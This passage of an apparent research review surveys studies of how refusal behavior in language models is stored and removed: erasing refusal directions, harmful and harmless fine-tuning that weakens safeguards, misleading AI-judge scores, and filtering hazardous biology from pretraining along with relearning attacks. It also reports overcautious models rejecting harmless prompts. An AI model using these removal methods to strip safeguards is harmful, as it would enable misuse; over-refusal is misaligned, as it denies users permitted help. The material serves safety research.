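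The removal test supports that conclusion better. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the change along the leading directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate and preserved more of the gain in mathematics. A defense that filters fine-tuning in this way would also block useful learning.

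The researchers also compared the changes directly. The largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training. This is unexpected because alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so one would expect them to act on the same part of the network. When the researchers trained base models only to give safe replies, that change also overlapped most with mathematics training.

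These findings may be compatible with a single refusal direction or a small set of safety weights, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest changes that training had made. Wei and colleagues had also found that the weights most important to safety matter for general ability, and they reached their 3 percent figure only after excluding those weights. A model can therefore have a small part that serves only safety and a much larger part that serves both safety and general ability.

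A comparison of dominant directions may also miss the refusal direction because the signal along it varies too little. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) ranked the dimensions of the internal state by how much they vary between texts. In OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, the refusal direction fell in the lowest tenth, though a signal that varies little can still determine how a reply begins.

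Ponkshe and colleagues consider their results compatible with Arditi's. They think a direction can control refusal in one finished model without forming a region that stays in place during further training. The freezing experiment supports this view. But they tested only for linear structure, so they could have missed a safety region with a more complicated shape.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

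Recognition of harm is a better candidate for a shared mechanism than refusal. Wei and colleagues tried to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the output of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They could do so with over 95 percent accuracy for more than half of the 1,024 heads in the smaller Llama 2 model. Some of these heads may have responded to simple differences in wording, but information about harm was clearly widespread. Removing the most accurate heads also isolated refusal less well than removing the small set of safety weights.

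Reblitz-Richardson tracked how the directions for moral content and refusal formed in OLMo-3, using copies of the model that its developers released from many stages of training. He compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. By the end of pretraining, the moral directions had almost stopped changing, with a cosine of 0.999 to their final pretraining form. Post-training rotated them once, to a cosine of 0.757, and they did not change after that. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so most of it formed during post-training.

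Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3, which reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero but changed the model's moral judgments by only two points. He also swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. As he swapped more of the moral content, the model's moral judgments changed further, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm signal could produce. Refusal in this model seems to use only a narrow part of its representation of right and wrong. He ran the full test only on OLMo-3, and a simpler check suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 uses broader moral content.

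Other studies also separate recognizing harm from refusing. *Minionese* cites 2025 work by Zhao and others that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a model can still register a request as harmful when a trick prompt has suppressed the refusal. A model can apparently also detect that its own answer is harmful and keep writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of this recognition grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, although they are clear only when researchers insert a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

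In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe refusal as routing, a late step that connects recognition of harm to the choice of words. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmless examples, which made it far more compliant. The internal signal for refusal still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose higher.

If so, removing refusals does little damage to capability because it breaks only this last step and leaves the model's understanding intact. Removing what a model knows about harm can do much more damage. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial medical world in *Beyond Safe Data*, and leaving out every text that mentioned an unsafe outcome cut accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 percent.

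### Reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from chat models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can affect whether they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four reasoning models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so whether the model would refuse was not always settled before the reasoning began.

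The decision to refuse or comply could still come very early. In a model that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined it. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts each. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. That model was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, while the imitating model has no documented safety training of its own. This may explain the difference, though two models are too few to be sure.

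Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how much the written reasoning contributes to refusal in the same DeepSeek-trained model. Changing the internal state reversed a refusal in 39 percent of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place and in 70 percent when there was no reasoning, so the text was evidently helping to maintain the refusal. But when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed internal state, refusals reversed in 94 percent of cases. Refusal was less localized in this model but hardly any safer, because the internal state that drives the answer also drives the reasoning.

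Yamaguchi and colleagues did find a larger loss of capability. Erasing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically cut their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Halloran's weight editing also damaged reasoning models most. Refusal and reasoning may share more machinery in these models than in chat models. Alternatively, the chosen direction may have matched refusal poorly, or small errors may build up over a long chain of thought. In either case, a more precise change could remove the refusals with less loss of capability.

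## Safety lost when the fine-tuning data are harmless

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do some job better and aren't trying to remove its refusals. Their fine-tuning therefore tests whether safeguards persist, rather than whether they can be separated from capability. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on ordinary, harmless instructions and replies could still weaken a chat model's safeguards. Whether refusals survive depends a good deal on the data, the model and the training method.

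*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the increase came from training on general instructions. One instruction dataset raised compliance in all 21 adapter runs on seven of the models, by a median of 22 points. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, although mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2. Training all the weights raised compliance more than training an adapter, and changing only the random seed could shift the result by as much as 26 points.

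*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the proposed explanations into those based on the model, such as safety training that affects only the first few tokens of a reply, and those based on the data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests an explanation of the second kind. The researchers safety-trained Llama 2 base models on examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data of a later fine-tuning task. The safeguards broke more easily when the two sets of data were similar, and harmfulness differed by up to 10.33 percent. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on instructions does more damage than fine-tuning on mathematics, since safety training also consists of instructions and replies. But the effect is too small to account for the largest losses.

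### How a harmless update can bend toward safety

Wei and colleagues' finding that refusal depends on a small share of the weights makes these losses harder to explain. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. A random step in a space of *n* dimensions has, on average, only *d*/*n* of its squared length along any *d* chosen directions. In a model with a billion weights and 100 directions that matter to safety, that is one part in ten million. If harmless updates were random, they would hardly affect safety, so something must push them toward those directions.

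Springer and colleagues treat refusing as a skill, which they score by the probability that the model gives to ideal replies. They then use the Fisher information matrix *F*, which measures how sharply the model's predicted probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. After a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of skill is about

½ Δθᵀ *F* Δθ

The same size of step can therefore cost almost nothing in one direction and a great deal in another.

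The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Low-rank sensitivity means that nearly all the sharpness in *F* lies in a few directions, so only movement along those directions damages the skill much. Initial orthogonality means that the first fine-tuning update is almost at right angles to those directions. Curvature coupling means that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss (the error that training reduces) turns later updates toward those directions.

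Training moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. Let *g* be the slope at the start and *H* the matrix that describes how the slope changes from place to place. After a short time *t*, the weights have moved by

−*t g* + ½ *t*² *H g* + smaller terms

Initial orthogonality ensures that *g* has almost no component along the safety directions, but *Hg* can still have a large one.

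An invented example with two weights shows the effect. Suppose that raising *x* improves the new task, that any movement of *y* damages safety, and that the fine-tuning loss is −*x* + *cxy*, with *c* a positive number. Both weights start at zero, and training at first moves only *x*, at right angles to *y*. Once *x* has grown, lowering *y* also reduces the loss, so training starts to lower *y* too. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about −*ct*²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λ*y*², it is about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

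Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a model and a fine-tuning task meet the condition, the loss of skill early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfect at the skill, though they show that a weaker assumption is enough. It also assumes that the loss function is smooth and that the weights change continuously rather than in steps. The result holds only for a short stretch of training, excluding the very start, when the small initial overlap with the safety directions could cancel the turn.

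It is much less certain whether real fine-tuning meets the condition. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe replies to confirm that a few directions hold most of the sharpness. They did not measure curvature coupling, which the proof relies on, because that would take too much computation. They instead fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far the final change in the weights lay along the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones when they trained all the weights, but not clearly when they trained adapters. The score also depends only on where the weights ended up, so a path that headed toward the sensitive directions from the start could produce the same score as one that bent toward them later.

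The paper describes damage to alignment as unavoidable, a stronger claim than its results support. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after adapter training on 100 mathematics problems. A smaller Qwen model rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after training on the same problems. Other kinds of safety training can also last better, as Zhao and colleagues' mid-training did.

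### The last step before the answer

Guo and colleagues also use the Fisher matrix, but they look for where in the network safety fails. They measure safety by the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer, and general knowledge by the MMLU exam. The results for one Llama model show how much the training method matters.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (percent) | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
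|---|---|---|
| At release | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 harmless examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 harmless examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 harmless examples, adapter | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 harmless examples, adapter | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of safety. In a version trained on 256 additional safety examples, the share of unsafe answers rose from zero to 85.7 percent after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In a version trained on about 10,000 additional safety examples, it rose from zero to 59.6 percent.

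The MMLU score also fell by nearly 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was 28, when guessing would give 25. Guo and colleagues call this loss of general ability mild, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. "Mild" better describes the loss in their Qwen model, whose unsafe answers rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. The long adapter run on Llama is also a clearer case of safety declining before general ability, and it suggests that adapters delay the loss of safety rather than prevent it.

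One explanation is that the loss occurs in the routing step between recognizing harm and refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness of the safety directions rose 11.2 times in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. A small further change to those weights could therefore disrupt refusals much more than scientific answers.

Guo and colleagues then copied the internal state after the last layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9 percent of the margin by which refusing words had scored above complying ones. That is expected, because the model computes its next word almost directly from that state. The repair experiments are more informative. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example training. The models can hardly have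 learned from ten examples what counts as harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning.

Starting each reply with an apology also cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one model and from 85.7 to 34.8 percent in another. Guo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the fine-tuned models still represent harm. The evidence is weak because the same method worked on Qi and colleagues' base models.

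*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* tests the same idea in many more models. For each original chat model, the researchers trained a simple detector to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the detector separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. But just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The internal states had shifted furthest toward the harmless side for the harmful requests that a model went on to answer.

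Part of the detector's accuracy came from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. On requests from new sources, it was less accurate even in the original models. After refusals had weakened, it still kept much more of its original separation on these requests at the end of the request (a median of 84 percent) than just before the answer (46 percent). The study does not establish whether the drift causes the loss of refusals or only accompanies it.

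Guo and colleagues also tested the theory that a few harmless examples weaken safety because they conflict with it directly. They used one published method to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least. After fine-tuning on these, the Llama model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Direct conflict evidently makes the damage worse but is not needed for it. Springer and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, because an update that starts without conflict can still curve towards it, although the experiment does not show that this happened.

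### Stock refusals and natural ones

The way models refuse may be part of the reason harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Llama 3 opened half of its replies to the harmful instructions with the same phrase, while its most common opening for the harmless ones appeared in about 1 percent of replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model learns such a refusal as an "outlier", a fixed piece of text that has little to do with the request or with how the model normally writes.

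To test this, they trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fluent but unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural safe reply written for each request. A natural reply explains what is wrong with the request and may suggest something safer. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence in much the same way. Within about 100 steps, they could reproduce either almost perfectly, even for requests they had not seen in training.

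The researchers also measured the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly a batch of examples changes the weights. It was about 59 for the fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7 for natural replies. Adding an explanation to the fixed refusal lowered the figure to 26, which was not enough to make the template natural. These figures come from a single batch of four harmful requests and cover only the layer that produces the output. A large gradient means that the model assigned the text a low probability and had to change a lot to produce it, which does not by itself show that the model will forget it sooner.

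In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested forgetting by training three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe replies, then training them further on 10,000 ordinary instructions alone. An AI judge scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests before and after this second stage. The table gives the percentage of replies judged harmful.

| Harmful replies, before → after (percent) | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual safe replies | Natural safe replies |
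|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Natural replies gave the lowest rate of harmful output in every case, but that rate was still at least 58.7 percent after the continued training.

How much better safety lasts with natural replies than with fixed refusals depends on the measure. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 29.9 points with natural replies and 25.6 with fixed refusals, so the natural-reply version ended up safer only because it had started safer. But natural replies preserved a larger share of the initially safe behavior in all three models. Llama kept 61 percent of it with natural replies and 35 percent with fixed refusals. Natural replies had a smaller advantage over a chat model's usual replies,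 with a final harmful rate 3 to 8 points lower.

Stronger initial safety did not prevent the loss either. Zhang and colleagues also used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. With standard pairs, a Mistral chat model gave harmful replies to 0.06 percent of requests, but this rose to 75.4 percent after continued training. When the preferred replies were natural ones, the rate rose from 0.19 to 71.3 percent.

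In another test, the researchers continued training the Llama models on mathematics problems. Refusals fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent in the model with fixed refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent in the one with natural replies. Training on mathematics usually did little damage in the 138-model study, but that study used finished chat models and trained each on 1,600 examples. In this test, the researchers had only just taught a base model to refuse, and they trained it on 7,473 problems, repeating the full set three times.

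Natural replies are also longer, more varied and more closely tied to the request than stock refusals, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences. They also do not test models with more than eight billion parameters. The results give developers a reason to avoid stock refusals in safety training, but no reason to expect that training to survive further fine-tuning.

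### Mixing in safety examples

An older remedy is to include safety examples in the fine-tuning data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained base models on 20,000 general instructions and added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe replies. Without these examples, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, about 3 to 5 percent of the data, made the models much less harmful and hardly changed their scores on three standard tests.

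With 2,000 safety examples, however, the Llama model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. It seems to have learned to react to alarming words. When the safety examples were all phrased as questions, the model was less likely to reject a harmful request phrased as an instruction.

These experiments show that a small amount of safety data can teach a base model to refuse, but not that the refusals will last, because Bianchi and colleagues did not train the models any further. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. Safety examples made up a tenth of the first training set, but most of the benefit was gone after the second stage, which included none. These results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on earlier safety data than against adding safety data at every stage.

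Some theory supports adding safety data every time a model is fine-tuned. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes fine-tuning with a stand-in safety dataset and proves that including it reduces the loss of safety. Developers usually minimize a weighted sum of the safety error and the fine-tuning error. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) objects that this controls only the average safety error. If 95 replies become slightly safer and five become dangerous, the average may still improve. The paper instead proposes limiting how often safety gets worse.

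Guo and colleagues' repairs suggest that a developer could also restore the refusals after fine-tuning, using a few dozen examples. Most of their Llama models' test scores changed little, but one model lost more than 10 points on a reading test. Bianchi and colleagues' result is a reason to check repaired models for overcaution too, which those test scores would not show.

### Safety scores that mislead

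Nearly all of these results rely on an AI judge to decide whether a reply is harmful, and the judge can be wrong when fine-tuning has changed what the model can write. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should fine-tune toward a definite goal and measure both safety and progress toward that goal. They trained adapters for four small chat models on tasks with checkable answers and chose the version with the highest accuracy on each task, as a real user probably would. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard, a Meta model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

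| Model and fine-tuning task (percent) | Task accuracy, before → after | Replies judged harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, mathematics | 57.7 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, multiple-choice science | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen, 8 billion, multiple-choice science | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

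Both Qwen models scored as much less safe after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science because they had lost the ability to write a coherent answer. They had learned to answer with a single letter, and often did the same when asked a harmful question. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a lone letter helps no one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking coherence as well as safety. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, since a model that answers only in letters could still choose a harmful option.

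Besides incoherence, the choice of test questions, the length of training and the measure of safety can cause confusion. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmful rate well below the original model's on one set of questions and above it on another. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, so a researcher who stopped early would report a greater loss of safety than one who trained for the best accuracy. Counting refusals can also give a different trend from counting harmful content. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, harmful content became less common over the later passes while compliance increased.

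Two measures of safety differed widely in Zhang and colleagues' results. Before any continued training, Llama Guard judged 92.5 percent of replies from the Llama 3 base model unsafe, compared with 35.6 percent after training on natural safe replies, an improvement of 57 points. When another AI judge counted only replies with specific, usable harmful details, the figures were 27.5 and 20.8 percent, an improvement of 7 points. Under a stricter standard for detail, the model trained on natural replies did slightly worse than the one trained on fixed refusals, at 5.2 against 4.0 percent.

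The same problem affects comparisons between defenses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to fit the difference between a model's base and aligned weights. That difference may be a poor guide to safety, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that its main directions also contribute to general learning. On mathematics, SafeLoRA made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model safer and more accurate. On a set of science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the larger Llama model scored 69.9 percent and gave harmful replies 6.7 percent of the time. The ordinary adapter did better on both measures, with 74.1 percent accuracy and 3.6 percent harmful replies.

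## Hazardous knowledge left out of pretraining

Harmful fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the model already has the knowledge it needs to comply. A developer can try to keep the model from learning hazardous knowledge by removing it from the pretraining text. If that works, anyone who wants the model to have a hazardous ability has to teach it. The strength of this protection depends on how much training that takes and on whether the ability came from the removed text.

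### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered text. Their filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which an AI model extracted from about 15,000 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model reads the rest and rejects those that look hazardous. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

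When used alone, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labeled test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list flagged, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. Other versions used both stages, either throughout pretraining or only in a final phase that contained more scientific text. Every model, including an unfiltered one for comparison, trained on the same number of tokens.

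O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three other AI models all picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also made a second version that hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers gets the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

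| Filter (percent correct) | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keyword list alone throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list alone, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge that slipped through the filter, and some from skill at multiple-choice tests. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models alike by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

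General ability hardly changed, so the hazardous knowledge in these models was separate from most of what the general tests measure. But the models were weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 43 percent on the first version of the hazard test, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 65. A stronger model has more hazardous knowledge to lose, and may be better at working out what the filter removed.

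### Retraining an ignorant model

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains a model to scramble its internal state when it processes hazardous text. The two approaches did about equally well before any tampering. After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazard test did not change. Filtering therefore showed strong persistence, unlike refusals, which weaken under fine-tuning on harmless data. Ordinary articles can disturb a safeguard added on top of hazardous knowledge, but they don't teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

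In a harder test, the researchers deliberately tried to remove the protection by fine-tuning the models on about 24,000 papers close to the subject of the hazard test, in two passes totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training safeguards did. They fell behind in only one of the tampering tests, where the researchers altered the models' internal states directly and showed them the answer options.

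O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Each run took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one of the models from scratch. Rosati and colleagues' tests on rewritten versions of these models are another reason not to rely on the step count.

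O'Brien and colleagues think that data may become a bigger obstacle than computation to restoring the missing knowledge. A few dozen examples of compliance can undo refusals, but a model that never learned certain facts has to be trained on text that contains them. The datasets and tests in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover fairly harmless material. From this, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous data could be harder still to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to its effect on a model.

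### How much text relearning takes

Experiments from 2026 bear on that last question. They use smaller language models than *Deep Ignorance* but include each kind of model at several sizes, which shows how the effect of filtering changes with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole documents with blanking out only the medical words and phrases inside them.

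They measured ignorance by a model's average error in predicting the next token. Their largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they discarded medical documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model had used about 1/30 of the computation. Both gaps widened as models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in most other subjects, although blanking out tokens slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

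Resistance to fine-tuning grew less. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, blanking out tokens required 13 times as much text as a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Discarding documents, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, required 1.5 times as much. Although larger filtered models fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training to catch up, whichever method was used.

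*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a very small amount of text could be enough. It also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and tested whether a developer could suppress the subject during pretraining as well as filter it out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

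| Fine-tuning text needed (millions of tokens) | Documents removed | Tokens blanked out | Documents removed, then unlearning | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression required about 20 times as much text as filtering alone. It raised the model's error on medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. Error on biology rose much less, by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 with filtering alone. After much longer fine-tuning, the suppressed models were no worse at medical questions than those with blanked-out tokens, which means much of suppression's advantage was temporary.

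O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding false biology to the training text, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazard test. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The 0.10 million tokens in the table are hard to reconcile with the roughly 300 million that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 0.10 million is only 1/200,000 of its original training. The difference probably comes mostly from how the models were tested. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style without learning many facts, whereas the hazard test requires specific facts. The small models also knew less medicine to begin with, so the filtered ones had a lower standard to reach.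 The 300 million figure is therefore better evidence about usable knowledge, though it comes from one subject and one size of model.

When Glarou and Jaggi began suppression later in pretraining rather than at the start, relearning became harder, but their 521-million-parameter model performed worse on other subjects. The smaller models gained less from an early start. One explanation they offer is that a model at first uses the same internal features for medicine and other subjects, and that larger models separate them sooner. If that is right, whether two subjects share features can depend on the model's size and stage of training.

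Filtering has also worked in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. A capable one might help someone design a dangerous virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of pretraining made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins without damaging their predictions for other proteins. The effect tended to be stronger in the larger models.

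### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract containing the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the models' ability to read about it.

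Circuit breaking was more useful here. Models with that safeguard failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave better protection across the attacks than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in its prompt. Fine-tuning seems to have restored the model's ability to process the text, which contained the facts it needed.

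O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. This is less reassuring when a model can search far more papers than a person could, or explain passages that its user would not understand. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same limit to its advantage by leaving sensitive biology out of the model and giving only trusted researchers access to a database of it, though nobody can enforce that arrangement on a downloaded model.

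### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In 2025, Maini and colleagues trained models on text without toxic and otherwise harmful material, and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies, even after safety training. Another group found similar results. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand bad behavior to avoid it.

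O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one not. They tried several attacks, with and without added defenses, and scored the replies to 250 harmful requests. On average, the filtered versions were only slightly harder to change by fine-tuning, and not consistently so. They were much easier to mislead with prompts that contained a series of examples. Circuit breaking, however, protected these models.

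O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that has never read those documents cannot easily work it out. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request needs no such precise information, because a model can assemble that behavior from ordinary language, and a few examples are enough to prompt it. On this view, filtering can durably keep a model from knowing certain facts but cannot make it behave well durably, which may need its own training during pretraining.

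This is still a hypothesis. The two cases differ in more than the kind of trait, since the toxicity models were about a quarter of the size, came from a different project and were trained on different data. The hypothesis is consistent, though, with how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

Rathi and Radford's work helps explain why understanding matters more for propensities. They worried that a model without medical knowledge might not recognize medical questions, making it harder to teach the model to refuse them. But a simple readout of the filtered models' internal states could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model. It did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They suggest the models could detect unfamiliar material without knowing much about it. Toxic text lacks this signal of unfamiliarity, because its words also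 appear in harmless text that the filter leaves in.

The type of filter affected how well refusal training worked. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model pretrained with tokens blanked out refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more of the other requests. The model pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Fine-tuning could presumably remove these refusals as easily as any others, but a filtered model would still have little medical knowledge.

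### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Computer hacking fits neither category neatly. It requires some specialized facts, but also ordinary programming skills such as reading code, finding errors and trying again after failure. A rare large-scale comparison became possible in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training because it did not want an open release to extend what freely available models can do.

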